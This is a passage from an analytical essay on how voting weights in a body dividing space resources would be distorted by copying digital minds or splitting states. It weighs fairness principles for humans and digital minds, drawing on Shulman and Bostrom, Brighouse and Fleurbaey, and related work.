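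The state's share of all votes rises less than its weight does because the total number of votes grows too. The table shows these shares in percent, calculated from the 2026 populations on the assumption that the state has 0.3% of the world total of each quantity in the economic formulas.

| Formula | Share of votes before | Share of votes after |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5 | 0.5 |
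| IMF quota formula, if the new residents produce nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| IMF quota formula, if they add a tenth to world GDP | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Square-root rule | 0.6 | 10.8 |
| Schwartzberg's formula, if they produce nothing | 0.4 | 18.6 |
| Votes in proportion to population | 0.3 | 54.9 |

If votes are proportional to population and digital minds count, a state with 0.3% of humanity could pass anything that needs a simple majority. The square-root rule would reduce its share to a tenth of the votes, but it would still be very powerful because its largest rivals have about 4% each. If the threshold stayed at 55.5%, a bell-curve estimate puts the state's voting power at about 48%, up from less than 3%. For a majority on its own, it would need about 685 billion residents under the square-root rule, compared with 8.2 billion under proportional voting. If the number of copies doubled every year,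 the square-root rule would delay that majority by just over six years.

The square root is also hard to justify for copies. Penrose derived it by assuming that citizens vote independently, but identical copies with the same information would probably all vote the same way. If the state's 25 million humans vote by coin toss, the average margin is about 4,000 votes. Adding ten billion copies that all agree raises the margin to about ten billion, so a rule that set weights by the average margin would make the state's weight 2.5 million times as large. One could also argue that ten billion identical opinions should count as one, but then the formula would no longer count individuals.

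The double majority would limit the state's power to pass decisions more than its power to block them. To pass anything, the state would still need the votes of 106 others. But it would have 54.9% of the counted population, so no proposal could reach 65% without it. Under the EU's four-state rule, it would need three partners to block a proposal, and these could be as small as Tuvalu. Proposals the state supported would also pass more easily. The 106 other states would need only 1.84 billion people between them, so a decision could pass with the support of 23% of humanity instead of 65%.

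Schwartzberg's formula caps how much a state can gain by copying digital minds, because population accounts for only a third of the weight. But the cap is too high to help much. With about a trillion digital residents, the state would have just over a third of all votes and could block any decision that needed two-thirds.

Population doesn't appear in the IMF and World Bank formulas, so copies would affect a state's share only through the GDP they added. If digital labour added a tenth to world GDP, all of it in this state, the state's share of GDP would rise from 0.3% to 9.4%. GDP counts for half of the IMF formula, which gives the table's pre-compression figure of 4.8%. At the World Bank, where GDP counts for 80%, the figure would be about 7.6%. These are calculated shares, and actual votes would change only if the other members agreed.

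Under economic weights, a digital mind would add the same GDP as unconscious software that did the same work. A state that hosted a foreign company's data centres would get credit for their output even if the profits went abroad. Each extra copy of a digital mind would probably add less GDP than the one before. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if developers keep making copies as long as it is profitable, wages could fall towards the cost of running the hardware, which might be too little for a human to live on.

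Other governments would respond if one state multiplied its votes. If all 193 members registered ten billion digital residents each, India would have 11.5 billion residents and Tuvalu 10 billion, and population voting would be nearly the same as one state, one vote. States would more likely register as many as their computers could run, so votes would depend on computing power. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected most early digital minds to come from a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China.

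### Splitting a state

A rule that gives larger populations fewer votes per person rewards countries for dividing. Under a square-root rule, a state of 100 million people has 10,000 votes. If it splits into four states of 25 million, each has 5,000 votes, for a total of 20,000. In general, splitting a state of N people into n equal parts gives them n × √(N/n) = √n × √N votes, which is √n times the original total. Under one state, one vote, the total becomes n times as large, and with votes proportional to population it doesn't change.

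India has 4.6% of the votes under the square-root rule. If it split into 36 equal parts, one for each of its current states and union territories, those parts would together have 22.5%. Under the double-majority rule, their combined population would be the same as India's, but they would count as 36 countries instead of one.

Splitting would also bring a small gain in votes at the IMF. Each part would get its own basic votes, and trade among the parts would count as foreign trade, which would raise the openness variable. The compression exponent of 0.95 would raise the combined calculated share of 36 equal parts by about 20%, before rescaling.

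If a formula raises population to the power a, a state that copies digital minds until its population is k times as large gets k^a times the weight, and a state that splits into k equal parts gets k^(1−a) times the combined weight. The two gains multiply to k, so a formula that rewards one less must reward the other more. The table shows both gains for k = 100 and includes the exponent of 0.9 that fits Gelman and colleagues' data on real elections.

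| Formula | Exponent | Gain from 100 times the population | Gain from splitting into 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Square-root rule | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Weights fitted to real elections | 0.9 | 63 | 1.6 |
| Votes in proportion to population | 1 | 100 | 1 |

A state could also do both. If the state with 10.025 billion registered residents divided into 401 states of 25 million, each would have the same population and weight as the original state. Their combined weight would be 401 times the original weight under all four formulas, including one state, one vote.

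Splitting a state is much harder than copying a digital mind, because other governments have to recognize the new states and admit them. It also gains votes only if the parts keep voting together. Even so, the Soviet Union in effect had three votes in the UN General Assembly from 1945 to 1991, because two of its republics, Ukraine and Belarus, had their own seats.

The founding treaty could make the parts share the original state's weight. This would remove the incentive to split, but it would penalize people who wanted independence for other reasons. If a country of 50 million split in half, each new country would have about 3,500 square-root votes, while any other country of 25 million would have 5,000.

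### Counting only biological humans

The simplest defence against copying is to leave digital minds out of the population figures. This has a drawback even as a method of counting, apart from the question of whether a body may leave them out of its decisions altogether.

In 2014 Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed two principles that Shulman and Bostrom suggest as a test for arrangements of this kind. Under *substrate non-discrimination*, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of, such as neurons or silicon. Under *ontogeny non-discrimination*, the same is true if they differ only in how they came into existence.

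Equal moral status doesn't always mean equal votes, since children have the same moral status as adults but can't vote. A body could therefore treat digital minds differently without breaking either principle, provided it had a reason other than their material or origin. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing the reason by asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans in the same situation. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, they expect societies would restrict its use, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover the child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits. Similar limits on copying would then be fair to digital minds.

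Counting only biological humans fails this check for uploaded humans, people whose brains are emulated in detail on a computer. If a dying woman uploaded herself, made no copies, and kept her memories, opinions and friends, the census would drop her only because she now runs on a computer. If five million people in a state of 25 million did the same, the state would lose a fifth of its population weight, and its government would have a reason to ban uploading.

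Supporters of the rule could reply that it targets copying and uses silicon as a convenient marker for it. But the marker is inaccurate because, as Schwitzgebel notes, some AI systems might depend on processes too fragile or uncontrollable to copy. He calls it "noxious bigotry" to devalue AI friends who resemble humans in every relevant way just because they belong to another species. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates the problem with an imagined AI, Emma, whose mind is much like an adult human's. She lives under laws and economic rules that she has no part in making, and her developer won't let her form political views for fear of annoying customers.

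If the body made an exception for uploads and counted them as humans, people could again inflate the count by making copies, because an upload is as easy to copy as any other software.

Schwitzgebel also considers giving each AI a fraction of a vote equal to the probability that it is a person, for example 15%. In the example above, ten billion digital residents would then count as 1.5 billion, making the state slightly larger than India. He finds this compromise unsatisfactory because it would make second-class citizens of AI systems that really were persons, and because "15% of a vote could still wreak havoc".

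### Making copies share one vote

A body could count digital minds without letting copying add votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If a person makes 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, and a census would count them all as one resident. Their total stays the same however often they divide or merge, so a fission-fusion monster would gain nothing by splitting before a vote and merging afterward.

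This rule passes the substrate test, because it would also apply to biological humans who duplicated themselves. It is harder to reconcile with ontogeny non-discrimination. A copy that has lived its own life for thirty years may differ from the original as much as siblings differ from each other, but it would still have a thousandth of a vote because of how it came into existence. Identical twins also start as one embryo, and each gets a full vote. Schwitzgebel objects that copies who wanted to go on living separately would be underrepresented unless they merged, and merging might be like dying.

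A treaty that treated copies more like children, letting each one's share grow to a full vote over eighteen years, would only delay the problem. A government that made ten billion copies in 2035 would have ten billion full residents in 2053.

Uploaded humans are easier to handle under this rule. Someone whose biological body doesn't survive the upload keeps one vote. If her body survives, she and the upload have half a vote each, which is reasonable if she chose it. But if a company copied her scan a million times without permission, she would lose nearly her whole vote. To prevent this, the rule would have to ignore copies she never agreed to, and somebody would then have to decide what those copies were owed.

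AI systems that began as software are harder to deal with, because there is no existing person's vote for them to share. A company may have created them, and companies don't vote. If each new model counted as one new resident, developers could change a copy slightly and register it as an original. The body would need to define how different two minds must be to count separately, and it would need records of descent for billions of programs. Governments would keep those records, and they would benefit if the records were lost.

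### Freezing the census

A body could avoid these disputes by fixing each state's population on a set date and never updating it. Nobody would then have to decide which systems were minds or which minds were copies. The date should already have passed when governments announce it. If they agreed in 2030 to use 2031 populations, they would have a year to raise their counts by running more digital minds.

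A frozen census treats biological and digital minds alike after the census date, since neither a new baby nor a new copy changes the weights. It works well for uploads, because a person in the original count still adds to her state's weight after uploading. But an early date would exclude almost all digital minds, and a government could choose one for that reason.

The other drawback of frozen weights is that they would ignore changes in human populations for as long as the treaty lasted, much as IMF votes lag behind the world economy. Between 2017 and 2026, Nigeria's share of the world's people rose from about 2.5% to 2.9%, while China's fell from 18.5% to about 17%.

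Governments could soften this by limiting how fast weights can change. Suppose a state's official population could grow by no more than 3% a year, which is faster than almost any country grows now. Most states could then report their real human populations, and the state of 25 million would need about 200 years to register its ten billion digital residents. But a country that took in many refugees would have to wait years for all of them to count. And if states could use digital minds to reach the limit, every state would have a reason to grow by the full 3%, so the weights would soon stop following human populations.

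## Which formula would be fair to humans

Even if governments agreed on whom to count, they would still have to agree on what the votes should reflect. The existing and proposed formulas rest on equality of states, financial contribution, equal influence for every person, or some mixture of these. Some political philosophers argue that people should have more power over a decision the more it affects them, but none of these formulas follows that principle.

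There seems to be no published voting formula for a body that would divide resources between humans and digital minds. The closest is probably the set of voting weights that Forethought published in January 2026 for an AGI project, and MacAskill put political feasibility at the top of his list of criteria for that project. Applying principles of fairness to an allocation body therefore relies mostly on inference.

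### Equal influence, equal states and unequal stakes

Giving every person equal influence doesn't guarantee anyone an equal share of resources. Suppose each country's votes were proportional to its population and a simple majority could pass any division. The seven most populous countries have more than half of the world's people, so they could split the whole human share among themselves and leave nearly half of humanity with nothing.

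Supporters of equal votes for states can draw on *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, in which Abizadeh argues that pure majority rule conflicts with political equality because it overlooks the power people get from being numerous and the inequality that permanent minorities face. On this view, federalism and other checks on majorities need not be undemocratic. The people of a small country could well be a permanent minority in a body that divides resources, since every other country gains when they get less.

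But a small country can be protected without having as many votes as India. The usual reason for sovereign equality is that each people should run its own affairs, but most of the resources at issue lie outside every country. The right of Tuvaluans to govern Tuvalu doesn't imply that they should have 1/193 of the votes on how to use an asteroid.

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They measure stakes by how the options would affect a person's flourishing, so caring intensely about an issue doesn't by itself give someone more power. Under this principle, people with no stake should have no vote, and people with about the same at stake, as in most national elections, should have equal votes. The principle also supports local self-government, since the people who live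 in an area should make the decisions that affect it. Because many issues have worldwide effects, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the principle also calls for some kind of world government.

They defend the principle partly as a better expression of equal respect. If a decision would ruin one person and slightly please two others, equal votes let the two who hardly care overrule the one who does. They also prove a theorem about weighted majority voting. Let I(x) be a measure of how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that rises more slowly as I increases, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. The person's weight in a choice between x and y is

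weight = | f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) |

If everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total of f(I).

Suppose two people have a score of 100 and a third has a score of 4. One plan would raise the two well-off people to 121 each, and the other would raise the poor person to 25. Under a simple majority, the first plan wins by two votes to one. If f is the square root, each well-off person's weight is 11 − 10 = 1 and the poor person's is 5 − 2 = 3, so the second plan wins by 3 to 2. The second plan also has the higher sum of square roots, with 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 against 11 + 11 + 2 = 24.

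The weights would have to be recalculated for every pair of options, which makes them unsuitable for a treaty. They are also somewhat circular, because officials would need to know how much each option would change each person's life to calculate them, and with that knowledge they would hardly need a vote. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also want to weight votes by stakes, but they argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections and propose another.

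A rough proxy for stakes would be more practical. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, suggests using how long people will live with a decision, which would give younger voters more weight. If the division of resources were permanent, this would favor countries with young populations, though that is an inference, since Angell writes mainly about parliamentary elections. Axel Gosseries examines similar proposals in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), edited by Paul Bowman, and concludes that they face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections.

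Some stakes are too high for extra votes to be the right response. Angell imagines a group choosing a takeaway meal when one member is severely allergic to Italian food, and thinks it plausible that he should be able to veto that option. A comparable case for an allocation body would be a plan to cover the sea around Tuvalu with solar farms. A veto on that plan would protect Tuvaluans better than 0.5% of the votes on everything, without giving them power over matters that affect them no more than anyone else.

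### Whether contribution earns votes

When governments pool their money, it makes sense to give more votes to those that put in more. A government that lends the IMF $100 billion has good reason to want control over who borrows it. But an allocation body would mostly divide things that nobody has paid for, such as the sunlight that now passes between the planets. GDP, the largest term in the IMF formula, roughly measures how much a country could pay into a fund, but having a large economy on Earth doesn't give a country a claim to an asteroid.

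Somebody would have to pay to reach these resources. If a government spent $1 trillion on mining equipment and brought back material worth $50 trillion, it could fairly ask for its trillion back, plus a return that justifies the risk. Even if that return were several trillion dollars, most of the material would be left over, and paying for the equipment wouldn't entitle the government to decide how everyone else shared it. Anyone who thinks that the first person to use an unowned thing becomes its owner will disagree, but on that view an allocation body would have nothing to divide.

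A more serious reply is that powerful states would stay out of a body that gave them no more votes per person than anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom make the general point that parties with strong alternatives have little reason to accept a method that gives everyone's preferences an equal say. One could instead set the weights by bargaining power, but they warn that this comes "perilously close" to the idea that might makes right. Weighting by bargaining power also gives no guidance to a powerful party that wants to help the weak for their own sake.

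Bargaining power even decreases as stakes increase. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) applies the stakes principle to voluntary agreements, including those between states. A person with few resources has more at stake in a deal because he has less to fall back on without it. The United States might do quite well without a treaty on space resources, while Nigeria might get nothing. Nigerians therefore have more at stake in an agreement, and for the same reason their government has less power to set its terms.

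The chapter also distinguishes these stakes from what people stand to gain or lose leaving aside what they already own. By that second measure, everyone has roughly the same stake in how the Solar System's resources are divided, which suggests weights proportional to population. Weights based on what each country would lose without a deal would give poor countries even more than their share of the population. Neither measure produces weights close to the IMF's.

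The argument for giving powerful states more votes concerns what states will accept, not what they deserve. It still matters, because a fair body that the strongest states ignore would protect nobody. MacAskill makes a similar trade-off in proposing an AGI project that he considers less legitimate but more feasible than one led by the United Nations.

However, persuading powerful states to join doesn't require giving them more votes on everything. If the United States expected to end up with 15% of the resources by going alone, a guaranteed 16% should be enough, and a veto over changes to its own share would stop the other members from reducing it later. Americans would still get nearly four times the average share per person, which is hard to call fair. But this concession would be public in the treaty, and the American government would have no extra say in how the other 96% of humanity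 divided the rest.

### How much should go to humans

When governments vote on the human–digital split, nearly all of them might want the same thing. Humans everywhere have a selfish interest in a large human share, and they may also agree that past a certain point more resources would hardly improve their lives. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries, the digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do, get everything.
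- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of well-being, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that from an ordinary human point of view it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds could make the world much richer. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth (own calculation).

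They conclude that both sides should be glad to give up some chance of their favorite outcome for a better chance of the compromise. This would insure each side against being wrong about ethics and might prevent a conflict. The exact 0.01% figure isn't important. If humans got 1% instead, they would have a hundred times as much, and the total utilitarian would still get 99% of what she wants.

If every government would vote for a compromise of this kind, it passes under all the formulas, whether India has 0.5% of the votes or 18%. The threshold and the consequences of failing to agree matter much more. Suppose a treaty needs 85% of the votes, as at the IMF, and the United States has 16.5%, enough to block it alone. If humans receive 10% of all resources and divide them by IMF votes, the United States would get about 1.6% of everything. If a failed vote would start a race for resources in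 which the United States expects to win more than that, it has a reason to block the treaty, even if that leaves all other humans worse off.

If no one could claim new resources until the members agreed, the United States would gain nothing by blocking. It would have an incentive to vote for any division that gave it a reasonable amount. A ban on early claims would therefore protect humans more than a change in the weights would. The ban would be hard to establish because states would have to accept it before they knew what the division would be, and the strongest states would have to enforce it against themselves.

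Humans could still disagree about the split. Shulman and Bostrom's 90% figure assumes that people value additional resources less as they grow richer. But for someone who wants as many human lives as possible, twice the resources are about twice as good, so a human share of 0.01% is worth about one ten-thousandth of having everything. Someone who cares about power more than comfort might also reject such a split, because humans with a tiny share would depend on the goodwill of digital minds, however rich those humans were.

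People also disagree about whether to create digital minds. On one view, morality is about making existing people happy, and there is no duty to create happy new ones. People who hold this view might want to prevent super-beneficiaries from existing if they expect them to take resources from humans. Someone who thinks it is an enormous loss when possible happy lives never exist would want to create as many of them as possible. Shulman and Bostrom expect wider agreement on preventing the creation of digital minds that suffer terribly, even if this requires some sacrifice from humans.

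If these disagreements divide every country in much the same way, the weights still won't matter much, because each government will face roughly the same public. They will matter if the divisions follow national borders, for instance because one country's main religion teaches that machines can't have souls.

Governments may also disagree about the split for financial reasons. A government that could tax or direct the digital minds in its country might prefer a large digital share because it would control much of that share. The share would look like a concession to digital minds but would let the government take resources from other humans. Governments' interests in the split would coincide only if digital minds controlled their own share.

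### How the human share divides

Voting weights matter most when states divide the human share among themselves. The members could agree to share resources in proportion to votes, much as the IMF distributes new SDRs in proportion to quotas. The table shows what this would mean if the human share averaged $10,000 a year for every person on Earth. The figures are rounded and calculated from the same populations and votes as the comparison of the formulas above.

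| Citizen of | Shares follow population | Shares follow the square-root rule | Shares follow IMF votes | Equal share for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $10,000 | $2,600 | $1,500 | $290 |
| United States | $10,000 | $5,300 | $39,000 | $1,200 |
| Nigeria | $10,000 | $6,400 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Tuvalu | $10,000 | $1.0 million | $2.6 million | $46 million |

If each country's share of resources matched its share of votes, an American would receive about 27 times as much as an Indian with the IMF's voting weights. Under the square-root rule, both would receive far less than an equal share, because the rule moves resources from large countries to small ones. An Indian would receive about a quarter of an equal share because India has 1.48 billion people, but the size of her country's population is no reason to think that she needs less.

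Penrose's argument can't justify such a result, because he was trying to equalize influence over decisions, and people can have equal influence without receiving unequal amounts of money. His rule may not even equalize influence here, because when countries compete for resources, nearly every Indian will want India to get more, and nearly every Nigerian will want the same for Nigeria. Kurz and colleagues found that when compatriots agree like this, equal influence calls for weights proportional to population.

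Population weights are still dangerous with a simple majority, because seven countries could take everything. A higher threshold would help, but it would also let a smaller group block the division.

A minimum share for every country would work better. Suppose the treaty guaranteed each country at least 80% of an equal share per person and let the members divide the remaining fifth by vote. If that fifth followed IMF votes, the least equal of the formulas for India and the United States, an Indian would get about $8,300 and an American about $15,900. The American would get 1.9 times as much as the Indian, compared with 27 times without the minimum. A government that represents many poor people should therefore probably bargain harder over the minimum than over its votes.

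A minimum share per person doesn't account for some people needing more than others, or for a dollar buying more in India than in the United States. Under the stakes principle, the poor should receive special attention, because a given sum changes their lives more. But equal amounts are much easier to verify than equal benefits, and states with opposing interests would keep disputing who needed more.

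Equal payments to governments also don't guarantee equal payments to people. A dictator could keep his country's share. The treaty could require governments to pay individuals directly, but inspectors would need to check that they did, and an undemocratic government might refuse to admit the inspectors.

### Whether humans may decide alone

All of these formulas leave out digital minds. This is easy to defend when dividing the human share. If the split between humans and digital minds is already fixed, digital minds have little or nothing at stake in whether Nigeria or Germany gets more of the human part, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle gives no vote to people without a stake. Leaving them out is harder to defend when deciding the split itself because, if digital minds exist and have interests, that decision may affect them more than any other ever made.

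*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* treats this kind of exclusion as a wrong in itself. Emma, the humanlike AI in its example, can't vote, own property or freely enter contracts, and her developer looks after her well-being only when it is profitable. According to the paper, rational agents like her have a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements they live under, so she would be wronged even if humans treated her generously.

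Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Artificial Persons*. Their two conditions for being a person, a sense of justice and an idea of a good life, come from the political philosopher John Rawls. They argue that an AI system that met both would be entitled to full political enfranchisement and to equal consideration when society distributes opportunities and resources. They don't think any current system qualifies.

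They also object to making AI systems prove that they are sentient before anyone listens to them. Humans can't prove their own sentience to a determined skeptic, and nobody asks them to. Throughout history, powerful groups have denied others rights by claiming, despite all appearances, that those people lacked some inner quality. A body that excluded digital minds until they passed such a test could exclude them forever.

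In Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg set a higher bar for political participation. They argue that participants must not only be affected by a decision or subject to it, but also be agents and be capable of sentience or consciousness. Being an agent might mean being able to follow the law or recognize legitimate authority. They think political decisions could conceivably affect AI systems in relevant ways, but find it far less clear that AI systems will ever meet the other two conditions. On this view, humans might be right to decide alone today but wrong to do so in 2050 if AI systems meet all the conditions by then.

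Humans could also claim a special right to favor their own kind, as states favor their own citizens over poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution, because people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. An appeal to community wouldn't clearly help either. If people owe more to those who share their daily lives, they might owe more to a digital assistant they have worked with for years than to a stranger on another continent.

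Adding digital minds to the electorate would not solve the problem for humans. Apart from the problem of copying, a body that gave votes in proportion to stakes would have to give super-beneficiaries nearly all the power, because they have the most to gain, and they could then vote themselves all the resources. No source draws exactly this conclusion, but Gustaf Arrhenius comes close in the same collection. He imagines "guardian angels" who vote on behalf of people who don't exist yet, and finds that some versions of the principle that everyone affected should have a say lead to total utilitarianism.

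### Separate consent

Humans and digital minds could instead decide separately, each by its own rules, and a split of resources would take effect only if both groups accepted it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the possibility that the two might live under separate constitutions and relate to each other somewhat as peoples do in Rawls's theory of international justice. They don't say whether this would be better than a single shared constitution. They also don't discuss votes on resources, so applying their idea here is an inference.

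*Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* offers some support for this arrangement, arguing that people can have a fair say in what affects them by being free to make or refuse agreements, without all voting in one body. The arrangement would also remove the incentive to copy digital minds to gain votes in the allocation body, because a billion new ones would still belong to a group that consents or refuses as a whole. Humans could then choose their formula without worrying that it would be used to count digital minds.

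Separate consent would, however, give two groups of very different sizes the same power to refuse, like a one-state-one-vote system with only two members. Three digital minds could block a division that affected eight billion humans, or eight billion humans could block one that affected a trillion digital minds. The groups might also be internally divided. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds could differ more from one another than a human differs from a cat, so a delegate who spoke for emulated humans might know very little about other digital minds.

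The agreement would also be only as fair as the conditions under which the groups made it. According to the chapter on markets, both parties need enough information to judge their own interests and roughly equal opportunities to walk away. A digital mind on a company's server can't walk away if the company can switch it off, and decades later humans might be the ones who couldn't refuse. Discussing Rawls, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that people normally cooperate because they are roughly equal in power and need the same scarce resources. Artificial persons might not meet either condition, so they could have little reason to bargain with humans.

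The most awkward problem is that humans might design the minds whose consent they need. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect human property and privileges. They think this might be a defensible compromise, since societies already protect minorities with costly needs, such as the elderly and people with disabilities. But they ask whether anyone would approve of genetically engineering children to support their parents' privileges, even though nearly everyone accepts teaching children to respect their parents.

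*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* is more skeptical of such consent. Emma couldn't agree in advance to the training that would make her agreeable. Her developer deceives her to test how she behaves, so her consent wouldn't be informed. And training changes her so much that her agreement at one stage wouldn't show that she still agreed later. The paper also argues that humans should demand stronger evidence of consent when the arrangement mainly benefits someone else, as it would if a digital mind accepted 0.01% for itself and left the rest to humans.

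If digital minds don't exist yet, or nobody can tell whether they do, no one can obtain their consent. Human trustees could represent them, as Arrhenius's guardian angels would represent future people, but the trustees would have to guess what digital minds wanted. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that humans can imagine the standpoint of a being that might have no inner life. They note that an AI system trained on a vast amount of human writing would probably understand humans better than humans would understand it.

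MacAskill recommends that an AGI project avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and an allocation body could do the same. It could guarantee humans a share large enough for a very good life, divide that share among them, and leave most of the remainder unassigned until digital minds could speak for themselves or researchers had better evidence that they couldn't. Humans would not need anyone's consent to divide what they already had a strong claim to. But a state or company might try to take the unassigned part first, so the members would have to enforce the ban on early claims for much longer.
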